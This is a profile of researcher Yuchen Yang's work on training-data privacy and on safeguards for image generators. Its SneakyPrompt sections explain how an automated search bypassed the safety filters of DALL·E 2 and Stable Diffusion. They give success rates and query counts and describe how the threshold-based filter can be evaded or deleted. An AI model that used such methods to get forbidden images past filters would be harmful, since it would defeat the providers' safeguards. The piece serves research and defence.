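# Yuchen Yang: research on the security and privacy of machine learning and generative models

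## Yang's career, from Johns Hopkins to Penn State

Yuchen Yang is a computer security researcher who works on the privacy of training data and the safeguards on generative models. Since July 2025 she has been a tenure-track assistant professor in the College of Information Sciences and Technology at Penn State. Her best-known paper, *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023), presents an automated way to bypass the safety filters on text-to-image models, which generate an image from a written prompt. These filters check the prompt, the image or both, and block output the provider forbids.

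MIT Technology Review and IEEE Spectrum covered that work in November 2023. A later interview in The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, *SneakyPrompt* (2023), introduced her as a third-year doctoral student. She finished her doctorate in May 2025.

### Johns Hopkins and Cao's group

Yang earned her PhD in computer science at Johns Hopkins University. Her adviser was Yinzhi Cao, technical director of the university's Information Security Institute. According to Cao, she was in his group from April 2020 to May 2025.

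It was in some ways an odd place to study generative models, because Cao's group mostly looks for flaws in web software using program analysis, the systematic examination of code to work out what it can do. In one 2022 project, the group found 2,738 live websites vulnerable to prototype pollution, an attack that tampers with the template from which JavaScript objects inherit their properties. Another project that year led to 70 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Less of the group's work is on machine learning. Going by titles, about 14 of the 68 journal and conference papers on Cao's CV deal with it, and Yang co-wrote six of those.

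Yang did much of this work with the same few people. She, Bo Hui and Haolin Yuan all started with Cao in April 2020, Yuan at first as a master's student. The three share equal first authorship on three papers and took turns being listed first, Hui in 2021, Yuan in 2022 and Yang in 2023, so the order of names on those papers is almost no guide to who did what. Yang also worked closely with Neil Gong of Duke University during her doctorate. Yang, Hui, Yuan, Gong and Cao all appear on each of her first five papers, the fifth of which is SneakyPrompt.

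### Threat models and published attacks

Security papers usually set out a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Without one, the claim that a filter is secure has no definite meaning, because the same filter may stop everyone who types a blunt request but fail against someone who uses a script to make a few hundred attempts.

An attacker with closed-box access sees only a system's outputs, as any customer of an online image generator does. Open-box access also includes the model's internal parameters, as when a developer posts a model for anyone to download. (Many paper titles use the older terms, black-box and white-box.) An open-box attacker can use the parameters to calculate which change to an input will shift the output most, while a closed-box attacker has to find it by trial. The difficulty of a closed-box attack therefore depends on how many queries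 it needs, and a provider can make such attacks harder by charging for queries or closing suspicious accounts.

What the attacker is usually looking for is an adversarial perturbation: a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong result. For a classifier *f* and an input *x*, the task is to find a change δ such that

*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size the attacker allows. On a photograph, δ can be a pattern across the pixels too faint for a viewer to notice. Prompts are harder to change subtly, because the attacker has to swap whole words or fragments of words. The useful test for a prompt is whether the resulting image still shows what the attacker wanted.

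Researchers usually justify publishing attacks on the grounds that testing them exposes weaknesses and helps developers strengthen their safeguards. Haohan Wang and Haibo Jin, who develop jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its provider forbids), gave this reason to the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2025). A defence has not been tested well if only its designers have tried to break it. Publication also carries a risk, since people who want forbidden images can read the papers too. Wang also complained that a lot of jailbreak research probes systems in ways real people won't try, which makes the loopholes less significant. Readers can fairly ask whether this is true of any attack paper, including Yang's, and can look for the answer in its threat model.

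### From private data to image generators

Several researchers share Yang's name. The bibliography database dblp lists the Johns Hopkins researcher as *Yuchen Yang 0001* and has separate entries for namesakes in Singapore and at Fudan University. Penn State's research portal also lists papers under her name on segmenting medical images and on predicting speakers' demographic traits from recordings. None of these papers shares a co-author with her security papers, so they are probably other people's work.

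Her Penn State biography lists papers at ACM CCS, a leading security conference, and EMNLP, a language-processing conference, but doesn't give their titles. The CCS paper is almost certainly *SafeGen* (2024), by Li, Yang and colleagues, which presents a defence for image generators. The EMNLP paper is *RippleCOT* (2024), by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, on updating facts in language models. Both papers give the same Johns Hopkins e-mail address for Yang, and Cao is a co-author of *RippleCOT*. The most recent paper in the table, *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2026), by Jiang, Hu and colleagues, lists her at Penn State.

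| Year | Venue | Paper | Yang's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | NDSS | *Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons* | 2nd of 6, equal first |
| 2022 | ECCV | *Addressing Heterogeneity in Federated Learning via Distributional Transformation* | 3rd of 6, equal first |
| 2023 | DSN | *Fortifying Federated Learning against Membership Inference Attacks via Client-level Input Perturbation* | 1st of 7 |
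| 2023 | USENIX Security | *PrivateFL* | 1st of 5, equal first |
| 2024 | IEEE S&P | *SneakyPrompt* | 1st of 5 |
| 2024 | ECCV | *Follow the Rules* | 1st of 5 |
| 2024 | ACM CCS | *SafeGen* | 2nd of 7 |
| 2024 | EMNLP (Findings) | *RippleCOT* | 2nd of 4 |
| 2025 | USENIX Security | *CertPHash* | 1st of 5 |
| 2026 | EACL (Findings) | *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models* | 3rd of 5 |

NDSS, USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and ACM CCS are the four most prestigious conferences in computer security. ECCV covers computer vision, DSN covers dependable systems, and EACL is another language-processing conference. "Findings" is a companion volume for papers that reviewers judged sound but organisers did not select for the main programme.

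Yang's first four papers were on data privacy. They concern membership inference (working out whether a given record was in a model's training data) and federated learning (training a shared model across many participants who keep their raw data to themselves). She then turned to image generators, though the two subjects overlapped. She and her co-authors posted SneakyPrompt on 20 May 2023, and two of the privacy papers appeared that same year. Hui and Yuan moved in a similar direction, with a 2024 paper on extracting the hidden instructions of language-model applications. Yang's work on detecting illicit content came later, with CertPHash (2025), a method for matching images against known ones. Her 2024 paper on spotting abnormal events in video doesn't fit this sequence neatly, and she returned to image generators in a 2026 paper.

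Yang's research may have built on older work in Cao's group, though this is inferred from titles, dates and author lists. DeepXplore, which Cao co-wrote in 2017, automatically tested neural networks with open-box access. PatchAttack, from 2020, attacked models with closed-box access and used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. SneakyPrompt also uses closed-box access and reinforcement learning. The link between the older work and CertPHash looks firmer. In 2023 Cao and others published *Squint Hard Enough*, an attack on perceptual hashes, which are short codes computed from images so that similar-looking images get similar codes. CertPHash defends the same kind of system, and Neil Fendley, who co-wrote the attack paper, had also worked with Yang on the DSN paper.

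Machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model, may be a fourth thread. Cao's 2015 paper on it with Junfeng Yang won a Test of Time award in 2025. Yuchen Yang has a 2024 preprint on the same problem, *Pseudo-Probability Unlearning*, according to the online publication list *Yuchen Yang*.

### SafeGen and RippleCOT

Yang wrote SafeGen with six researchers at Zhejiang University, and the team tested the defence with SneakyPrompt, her own published attack.

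Li and colleagues started from the weaknesses of existing protections. Safety filters sit outside the model, so anyone running an open-source generator can delete them from the code. They also failed to detect 23.8% of adversarial prompts and explicit images in the team's user study. Other defences alter the model itself by suppressing sexual words and concepts, but a prompt can produce an explicit image without using any of these. The name of an adult film actor may be enough. Developers can also retrain a model from scratch on cleaned data, but this took as long as 200,000 hours of computing for one version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-source generator.

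Li and colleagues instead adjusted only the generator's self-attention layers, using a small number of images, so that it would stop treating explicit pictures as part of the range of realistic ones. Such generators start with random noise and remove it step by step until an image is left. During this process, cross-attention layers bring in guidance from the prompt, while self-attention layers relate each part of the picture to every other part and pull the result towards what real images look like. Self-attention layers can learn from pictures alone, so the training uses no text and the defence does not rely on recognising a suspicious prompt.

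The team compared SafeGen with eight other defences. The test prompts included a public collection of unsafe prompts shared by users, 400 prompts made by reproducing the SneakyPrompt attack, and 56,000 captions that a captioning model had written for real pictures. The team also used ordinary prompts to check that harmless images still came out well. SafeGen removed 99.4% of sexual content, the best result of the group. This strong result comes from the designers' own benchmark and covers only sexual imagery, not violence or anything else a provider might forbid. Someone who has downloaded the model can't simply delete this defence as they could a filter, but they could try to train the missing ability back in.

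RippleCOT is the outlier on Yang's list because it is mainly about knowledge editing rather than security. Knowledge editing means changing a single fact in a language model without retraining the whole model. This is difficult because facts are connected. A model told that a company has a new chief executive may still give the predecessor's birthplace when asked where the company's chief executive was born. Researchers call an edit's consequences for related facts the ripple effect, and they test for it with multi-hop questions, which take several linked facts to answer. Some recent methods leave the model's parameters unchanged and supply the new fact in the prompt along with a worked example. Zhao and colleagues added chain-of-thought reasoning to this approach, so that the example spells out the intermediate steps from the edited fact to the answer.

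### At Penn State

Yang describes her interests as computer security, privacy and trustworthy AI, with an emphasis on deploying AI systems in ways that fit societal values. She reviews papers for IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and DSN, the machine learning conference ICLR, the vision conference ICCV, and the security journal TDSC. One of her doctoral students, Zhiqi Wang, came from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and was in the first year of the PhD in 2025. Wang had already co-written a paper on membership inference, the subject of Yang's first publication.

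Her university biography also says her research is included in the "Normalized Top-100 Security Papers". The security researcher Konrad Rieck compiles rankings of the most-cited papers from the main security conferences. As Boing Boing's *Ranking the most influential computer security papers ever published* (2018) explained, the normalised version tries to offset the advantage that older papers have had longer to collect citations. It compares each paper with the average for its year.

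Adjusting for publication year makes a large difference. In mid-2025 the top entry in TU Berlin's *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers* was a 2024 study of jailbreak prompts with 699 citations, 9,008% above the average for its year. The 2004 paper on Tor, the anonymity network, had 6,666 citations in the parent list, *Influential Security Papers*, but was only 2,742% above the average for its year. These figures imply that the average 2024 paper had fewer than eight citations at that point, so a 2024 paper with a hundred would have been about 1,200% above average. A high rank therefore means that other researchers took up a paper unusually fast for its age. The ranking measures attention, so papers on fashionable subjects have an advantage. Penn State does not name the paper that earned Yang her place, but it is most likely SneakyPrompt.

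## Protecting training data: membership inference and federated learning

Yang, Hui and Yuan share first authorship on three papers. One presents an attack on the privacy of training data, and the other two are about federated learning, which keeps that data on its owners' machines.

### How membership leaks

Membership inference can expose private information even though the attacker already has the record, because being in the training data can itself be sensitive. For example, if a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who confirms that a person's record was in the training data learns that person's diagnosis.

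The attack is possible because a classifier returns a probability for each possible answer, and these probabilities tend to be different for records it trained on. The top probability is often higher, for example. In 2021, many attackers learned to spot the difference by training a shadow model, an imitation of the target whose training records they knew. This works badly if the imitation is poor. Simpler attacks classify a record as a member of the training data if the model's top probability passes a threshold, but using a single threshold is crude.

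*Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proposed BlindMI, an attack that needs no shadow model. By default, the attacker has closed-box access and sees the full list of probabilities for each query. The attacker doesn't know the model's design or the correct labels of the records under test.

The attacker starts by making some records that are almost certainly not in the training data, for instance by running an edge-detection filter over existing images. Twenty are enough. (On a set of retina scans, using 10,000 raised the score by only about one point.) The attacker then queries the model with these known non-members and with the target records, keeps the three highest probabilities for each, and measures the distance between the two sets:

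D = ‖ (1/*n*) Σ φ(*y*ᵢ) − (1/*m*) Σ φ(*z*ⱼ) ‖

Here *y*ᵢ are the outputs for the *n* target records and *z*ⱼ the outputs for the *m* non-members. The function φ maps each output into a space where differences between the two sets show up as a gap between their averages.

Next, the program moves one target record into the non-member set and measures the gap again. If the record is a non-member, removing it makes the target set less like the non-member set, so the gap widens. If the record is a member, adding it makes the non-member set more like the target set, so the gap narrows. The program keeps the moves that widen the gap and repeats until no move does, then labels the remaining target records as members. Some non-members also remain because the model's outputs for them look like its outputs for members.

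### BlindMI's scores

The team tested BlindMI on eight datasets against six other attacks, three of which also work without correct labels. Half of the target records in each main test were members. The main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged records that really are members) and recall (the share of members that the attack flags). These are the results for an attacker without the correct labels, in percent:

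| Dataset | BlindMI F1 | Best rival F1 | BlindMI precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 64.2 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| Retina scans | 77.7 | 71.1 | 66.2 |
| Colorectal cancer tissue | 75.1 | 71.7 | 65.4 |
| Location check-ins | 86.2 | 78.4 | 75.9 |
| Shopping histories | 78.0 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Texas hospital stays | 85.5 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 93.9 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Bird photos | 96.8 | 71.4 | 95.5 |

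BlindMI had the highest F1 score in every row, but an attack that simply labelled every record a member would still score 66.7%, with 50% precision and 100% recall. BlindMI scored slightly below that on the census data, where its precision was no better than chance. The best competing attacks on the census and shopping data also scored below 66.7%, so BlindMI's large leads there partly reflect weak competition. Its strongest results came from photo collections with 100 or 200 classes, and Hui and colleagues point out that models with many classes tend to generalise less well, which makes them easier to attack.

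BlindMI's result was more impressive in a harder test with 39 non-members for every member. It reached an F1 score of 57.5% on CIFAR-100, while the other attacks fell below 30%. The attacker had the correct labels this time. Flagging every image as a member would score only about 5%, so BlindMI was clearly picking up a real signal. But with an F1 score of 57.5%, precision could be as low as 40%, so most of the images it flagged could have been non-members.

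The team limited its claims to single classifiers, leaving out generative models and federated learning. They noted that a provider can weaken the attack by restricting queries or by returning only the predicted label rather than probabilities. They thought differential privacy, which adds random noise to training, was probably the best defence. They reported beating it, but they tried noise settings only up to 0.01, which is far too low to give a meaningful guarantee.

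Later researchers have questioned how much such rankings show. Niu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, tested 15 attacks, including three versions of BlindMI, across 588 scenarios. They found that some published comparisons were misleading because an attack's rank depended heavily on the composition of the target data. On one image dataset, a version of BlindMI and an older attack swapped ranks when only one property of the data changed. Niu and colleagues also cite a precision of 50.01% for BlindMI, about the same as its original result on the census data.

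BlindMI's case against shadow models has held up better. LiRA and RMIA, two leading recent attacks, both train such models. *ImpMIA* (2025) tested them with an attacker who knew nothing about how the target was trained, what its data looked like or what share of the candidates were members. With no false alarms allowed, LiRA found 0.17% of members on CIFAR-10, a ten-class photo dataset, and RMIA found 0.01%.

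### Federated learning with unlike data

A round of federated learning goes like this:

1. The server sends the current shared model to the clients, which may be hospitals, phones or other holders of data.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each client sends back the updated model and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the clients' models into a new shared model, and the next round begins.

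The averaging works well when the clients have similar data. But suppose one hospital's skin clinic sees mostly melanoma and another's sees mostly eczema. Their models diverge during training, and the average may not suit either hospital. The server can't fix this by mixing the records because it never receives them.

Yuan, Hui and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Heterogeneity in Federated Learning via Distributional Transformation*, tried to make the clients' data more alike from the model's point of view. In their method, DisTrans, each client learns an offset *t*, a pattern the same size as an input image, and blends it into every image *x* during both training and use. The model receives two versions of each image:

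(1 − α)*x* + α*t* and (1 + α)*x* − α*t*, with α = 0.3.

The two versions add up to 2*x*, so the original image can still be recovered. For each small batch of data, the client adjusts the offset to suit the model, then adjusts the model to suit the shifted data. It sends both to the server. If the clients' data are fairly similar, a small neural network on the server combines the offsets. If they are very different, each client keeps its own, since an offset learned on one kind of data is of little use for another.

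On CIFAR-10 with ten clients who all had every class of image, DisTrans reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for plain averaging. When the clients had few classes in common (80% on the team's scale of dissimilarity), DisTrans reached 89.1%, compared with 70.2% for plain averaging and 86.9% for the best competing method. DisTrans probably scored higher on the less similar data because the team tested each client only on the classes it held, which made the task easier for clients with fewer classes. It is therefore more useful to compare methods at the same level of dissimilarity.

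Yuan and colleagues reported an overall gain of 1% to 10% over earlier federated methods, though the lead was just 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 with similar clients. The method scaled well to 500 clients on CIFAR-100, reaching 64.5% against 50.7% for the best rival. It added at most about 1.2% to the data sent each round.

All of these tests used images. The team also found that the offsets overfit with more than one pass over the local data per round. DisTrans improves accuracy, but a larger limitation is that it has no formal privacy guarantee, and the server needs to know each client's mix of classes to combine the offsets. A hospital might therefore have to disclose how common each disease is among its patients.

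### Differential privacy and PrivateFL

Keeping records at home isn't enough, because a dishonest server can run membership inference on the models that clients send it. Differential privacy limits what any such attack can achieve. A randomised training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

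Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Suppose ε = 1 and some outcome has a probability of 0.10 when a person's record is left out. With the record included, its probability is at most 0.10 × 2.718 + δ, or about 0.27 + δ, where δ is a small allowance for the bound to fail. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 2, the limit is about 0.74 + δ. At ε = 8, the multiplier is nearly 3,000, so the formula places no limit on this outcome.

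A common way to meet the definition is to limit how much any one record can change the model during training, then add random noise to hide the record's remaining influence. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn, so accuracy falls. In *PrivateFL*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy falls much further in federated learning. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, privacy at ε = 2 lowered accuracy by 1.2 points when one party held all the data and by 12.5 points when the data was split among 100 clients.

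They attribute this to the noise making the clients less alike. Each client caps and perturbs its training differently, so the local models drift apart even if the underlying data are similar. DisTrans addressed the same problem with a different cause, and PrivateFL uses a related remedy. Each client passes its data through a transformation α*x* + β before training. The client starts with α = 1 and β = 0, which leaves the data unchanged, and then learns better values along with the local model in every round. Unlike a DisTrans offset, the transformation never leaves the client.

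Yang and colleagues chose this formula by experiment, in a search they describe as "by no means exhaustive". On MNIST at ε = 8, it raised accuracy from 81.1% to 89.2%. Replacing *x* with *x*² made the clients look even more alike but cut accuracy to 13.7%, because it destroyed features the model needed. Reducing the differences between clients therefore helps only if the images keep those features.

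The three ways to add the noise require different amounts of trust in the server. With local privacy, each client adds noise as it trains, which protects the client even from a malicious server. With distributed privacy, clients add noise to their finished models and a secure protocol combines them, but this can fail if the server deliberately breaks the protocol. With central privacy, the server adds the noise, so the clients must trust it. The table gives accuracy in percent with and without PrivateFL. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters, and DP-SCAFFOLD and PP-SGD are earlier methods that combine privacy with some adjustment for each client.

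| Setting | PrivateFL | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, central, pre-trained encoder | without | 86.1 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
| | with | 93.3 | 94.5 | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10, local, pre-trained encoder | without | 76.1 | 78.0 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| | with | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 91.9 |
| EMNIST, distributed | without | 69.1 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| | with | 77.6 | 80.6 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
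| MNIST, local, DP-SCAFFOLD | without | 30.6 | 44.8 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| | with | 53.1 | 55.7 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| EMNIST, central, PP-SGD | without | 22.2 | 36.5 | 60.7 | 89.8 |
| | with | 22.8 | 39.4 | 65.1 | 92.4 |

The abstract leads with 93.3% accuracy at ε = 2, but this is the most favourable case, which relies on a trusted server and on CLIP, an image encoder already trained on 400 million public image-text pairs. Plain federated averaging reaches 86.1% with the same server and encoder. When clients took part in only one training round, as phones might, PrivateFL improved accuracy on MNIST by one to five points.

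The benefit of PrivateFL also depends on the system it is added to. Bietti, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning*, proved that combining local models with a private shared one can improve the trade-off between accuracy and privacy. Adding PrivateFL to their method, PP-SGD, gained only 0.6 points at ε = 2.

More recent work has applied personalisation to image generators. *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) criticises two earlier systems of this kind for offering no formal privacy guarantee beyond ordinary federated training. The same criticism would apply to DisTrans. Newer papers still cite PrivateFL, including *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026), but a citation does not show that its results have been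 replicated.

### Is membership inference a good test of privacy?

Developers often check a model's privacy by running membership inference attacks on it. There is a live dispute about whether the results mean much.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that these tests exaggerate the danger. One reason is that experimenters usually make half of the candidates members, when in practice members are rare. If a share *p* of the candidates are members, then

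precision = *p* · TPR / (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR),

where TPR is the share of members that the attack flags and FPR is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. BlindMI was not among the 13 attacks in the review, but its published scores can go into the formula. If one candidate in ten is a member, its precision on retina scans falls from 66% to about 18%, and on bird photos from 95.5% to about 70%. These are rough figures, since BlindMI compares whole sets and its error rates may change with the mix.

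In their review, Jebreel and colleagues checked whether each attack was at least 95% precise under that one-in-ten assumption, computationally practical, and effective against a competitive model that had not overfitted. Only 16 of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset passed the precision test, and no attack met all the conditions. They conclude that differential privacy often reduces accuracy more than the threat justifies, especially in medicine, where a 1% drop can matter.

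This conclusion seems too strong. Many of the failures reflect the models that researchers happened to test, and for 24 of the 61 combinations there wasn't enough information to judge overfitting. LiRA and RMIA passed the precision test on most datasets, and failed mainly because of the computation they require or the quality of the target models. A 95% threshold is also high for something like an HIV diagnosis, where a 70% likelihood could already do harm. The criticism of average scores is stronger, and researchers have largely accepted it. *LeakBoost* (2026), for example, follows the newer convention of reporting how many members an attack finds at a very low false-alarm rate.

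Wang and Baracaldo (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, found that different attacks give different results, as do repeat runs of the same attack, so a model that passes one test may fail the next. They propose combining several attacks. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports a more basic flaw in tests on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. In eight test datasets, members and non-members differed in ways unrelated to the model, and simple methods that ignored the model beat the published attacks.

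Differential privacy avoids these problems when ε is small, because its definition covers every attack, including those not yet invented. If *S* is the set of results that lead an attacker to say "member", the definition gives TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. At ε = 2 and δ = 0.001, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can find at most 0.84% of members. At ε = 8, under the same formula, the attacker could find all of them, so only testing can show how much a model leaks. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) warns that such tests often use weak attacks, such as a threshold on a single signal. It instead measures an attack that combines several signals, at three levels of privacy.

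## SneakyPrompt and the safety filters of image generators

Safety filters on image generators have no guarantee comparable to that of differential privacy, so the main way to find out how well one works is to attack it. In SneakyPrompt, Yang and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that got past the filters on DALL·E 2 (OpenAI's image generator at the time) and Stable Diffusion and still produced images with forbidden content.

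Earlier attacks on these filters were largely manual. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered Stable Diffusion's filter and showed that disturbing images got past it easily. Yang and colleagues reported that this earlier method succeeded at most a third of the time, but the comparison is weak because they could test only the few examples printed in the 2022 paper. Their result on DALL·E 2, a commercial service with a secret filter, was more striking because none of the older methods they tried could get past the filter.

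### Three types of filter

Yang and colleagues couldn't find an existing classification of safety filters, so they made their own, based on what a filter examines.

A text-based filter checks the prompt, and may do so by looking for words on a list or by using a trained classifier to judge the whole request. This takes little computation because the provider can refuse before generating anything. But the filter doesn't check the picture, so it can miss a harmless-looking prompt that produces an explicit image, as with the actors' names in the SafeGen study. A word list may also block harmless requests, such as one for a breast cancer leaflet.

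An image-based filter checks the finished picture, so clever wording doesn't help unless it also changes what the picture looks like. It can only recognise the kinds of content it learned, however, and a filter trained on pornography may pass a picture of a massacre. It also struggles when the harm depends on context, as with a realistic picture of a politician at an event that never happened. (Matching an image's hash against a list of known images is a separate kind of screening, and is little use against new pictures.)

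A text-image filter uses both text and images, for instance by measuring how closely a picture matches a description. Yang and colleagues put Stable Diffusion's filter in this group, though it is a borderline case because the text it uses is a fixed list of unsafe concepts rather than the user's prompt.

The table gives the main results from the May 2023 version of the paper. A prompt counted as a success only if it passed the filter and the resulting image kept the forbidden content.

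| Filter | What it checked | Success at first | Success on reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Text classifier | prompt | 78.8% | 100% |
| Image classifier | image | 100% | 71.5% |
| Image classifier using embeddings | image | 100% | 69.7% |
| Stable Diffusion's own | image, against 17 concepts | 100% | 69.4% |
| DALL·E 2's own | unknown | 57.2% | 100% |

The search needed fewer than 25 queries on average against every filter, so charging for each query would have done little to deter attackers. Reusing a successful prompt worked every time against the text filters, because they give the same result for the same text. The image filters stopped about 30% of repeats, because the generator starts from different random noise and makes a different picture each time. DALL·E 2's results on reuse look more like those of a text filter, but OpenAI kept the system secret,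 so this is only a guess about how it works.

Yang and colleagues concluded that larger filters are harder to bypass. The text classifier, by far the largest with 67 million parameters, did best against new prompts. But the embedding-based image classifier took slightly more queries to bypass than the ordinary one, despite being about a tenth of the size. Five filters on one generator are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of type. ChatGPT wrote all 200 test prompts, so they may not resemble what real users ask for.

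### How Stable Diffusion's filter decides

Stable Diffusion's filter converts each finished image into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content. It then compares this with the stored embeddings of 17 unsafe concepts, using cosine similarity:

*s* = (*v* · *c*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*c*‖)

Here *v* is the embedding of the image and *c* is the embedding of a concept. The score is higher when the two embeddings point in more similar directions. If an image scores above a set threshold for any concept, the filter blocks it.

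Suppose six images have the following highest scores. The numbers are invented.

| Image | Highest score | Should the filter block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit photograph | 0.33 | yes |
| Explicit photograph, badly lit | 0.24 | yes |
| Explicit drawing | 0.19 | yes |
| Breastfeeding guide | 0.27 | no |
| Swimmers on a beach | 0.22 | no |
| Bowl of fruit | 0.08 | no |

With a threshold of 0.25, the filter misses two explicit images and blocks the breastfeeding guide. Lowering the threshold to 0.21 catches the badly lit photograph, but the filter still misses the drawing and now blocks the swimmers too. At 0.30 it blocks no harmless images but catches only one explicit image. Any threshold between 0.19 and 0.27 results in both kinds of error. Below that range, the filter catches every explicit image but blocks two harmless ones. Above it, the filter blocks no harmless images but misses explicit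 ones. Among millions of real images, the scores would overlap over a much wider range, so any threshold a provider could realistically use will result in both kinds of error.

The real scores were also close together. Yang and colleagues found that the original prompts averaged 0.546 with this filter and the altered ones 0.441, where anything above 0.5 counted as unsafe.

Adjusting the threshold can't help the filter catch content that none of its 17 concepts covers. Rando and colleagues found that the filter targeted sexual content and did not cover violence and gore. They also criticised its poor documentation, which made it hard for people building on Stable Diffusion to find such gaps.

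### Disclosure and press coverage

The May 2023 preprint was subtitled *Evaluating Robustness of Text-to-image Generative Models' Safety Filters*. In November the team changed the subtitle to *Jailbreaking Text-to-image Generative Models*, and the paper appeared at IEEE S&P in May 2024. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter gave the two titles in the wrong order.

In the November version, Yang and colleagues reported that they had disclosed their findings to OpenAI and to Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Stability AI offered to collaborate, but OpenAI did not reply. The study also had an exemption from its institutional review board, which oversees research on human subjects. Such boards mainly protect study participants, so an exemption gives little information about whether others might misuse the results.

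Press accounts differ on what OpenAI did next. ZME Science reported that the company had updated its models in response. DailyAI's *SneakyPrompts can jailbreak Stable Diffusion and DALL-E*, published on 18 November 2023, cited no statement from either company about a fix, but noted that the prompts in the paper no longer worked on DALL·E 2. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was still vulnerable when the paper came out.

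These accounts are compatible with the paper, because OpenAI could have changed its system without answering the researchers. The old prompts' failure is good evidence that OpenAI changed something, but it doesn't show that the paper was the reason. Nor does it show that a new search would have failed, since blocking a few published prompts is much easier than fixing the weakness behind them.

MIT Technology Review, IEEE Spectrum and other outlets quoted Cao and Gong rather than Yang, so the quotations shouldn't be taken as Yang's views. In Technology Networks' *"Nonsense" Prompts Trick AIs Into Producing NSFW Images*, Cao argued that the companies' systems were not doing enough to block such content. The OECD logged the finding in its AI incident monitor as *Researchers Bypass AI Image Generator Safeguards to Create NSFW Content* (2023), though the entry describes a demonstration by researchers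 rather than a case of misuse.

Some of the coverage overstated the result. The security research site SoS-VO summarized the IEEE Spectrum article under the title *AI Art Generators Can Be Fooled Into Making NSFW Images* and listed Midjourney among the generators whose filters the method could bypass. The May paper describes Midjourney's content rules but reports no tests on it.

### Should the team have published the code?

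Yang and colleagues said in the May preprint that they had made their code public. Releasing code is harder to defend than publishing the findings alone, because people who lack the skill to build a working attack from a written description can still run a finished program. Security researchers also often wait for a fix before releasing details of a flaw. OpenAI never told the team that it had a fix, and no update could reach every copy of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

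Cao's answer, quoted in *AI Art Generators Can Be Manipulated to Generate Inappropriate Content*, was, "Breaking things is part of making things stronger." Yang's later work offers some evidence for this, since the SafeGen team used the attack to test its defence. Releasing the code also added little danger for Stable Diffusion, because users could already delete its filter. DALL·E 2 is a harder case, because its users could not remove the filter and the code gave them a new way around it. However, OpenAI controlled the service and could change the filter for everyone at once. The team could perhaps have kept most of the benefit by publishing the results and sharing the code with researchers on request.

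The paper also proposed four defences:

- Check each fragment of a prompt separately, so that harmless words around a suspicious one don't hide it.
- Reject words that appear in no dictionary. The authors called this naive and warned that later attacks could restrict themselves to real words. It would probably also block many names, slang terms and spelling mistakes.
- Train the filter on prompts that have already beaten it. Attackers may still find new ones.
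- Remove sensitive material from the generator's training data, so that it never learns to draw it. Users might still get similar results by describing the content indirectly.

The May paper reports no tests of these, so they were suggestions for developers rather than a remedy released with the attack. SafeGen was closest to the last suggestion.

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has released several successors to DALL·E 2, so the 57% success rate is now of historical interest. Its newer systems combine several checks. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, OpenAI used classifiers to screen requests before they reached the generator. A second model, trained to reason about the user's intent and the content rules, then checked the inputs and the finished image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the same arrangement, except that a language model now does the initial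 screening. This addresses a weakness of the older filters, which mostly matched words or compared embeddings without accounting for the user's intent.

Extra checks don't remove the trade-off between missing harmful images and blocking harmless ones. In one test reported in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), blocking prompts and outputs kept 96.9% of results safe, and the system avoided wrongful refusals 89.9% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the safe share rose to 97.5%, but the system avoided wrongful refusals only 83.0% of the time.

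For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. These are some of the results for the version called Sunburst, in percent:

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 |
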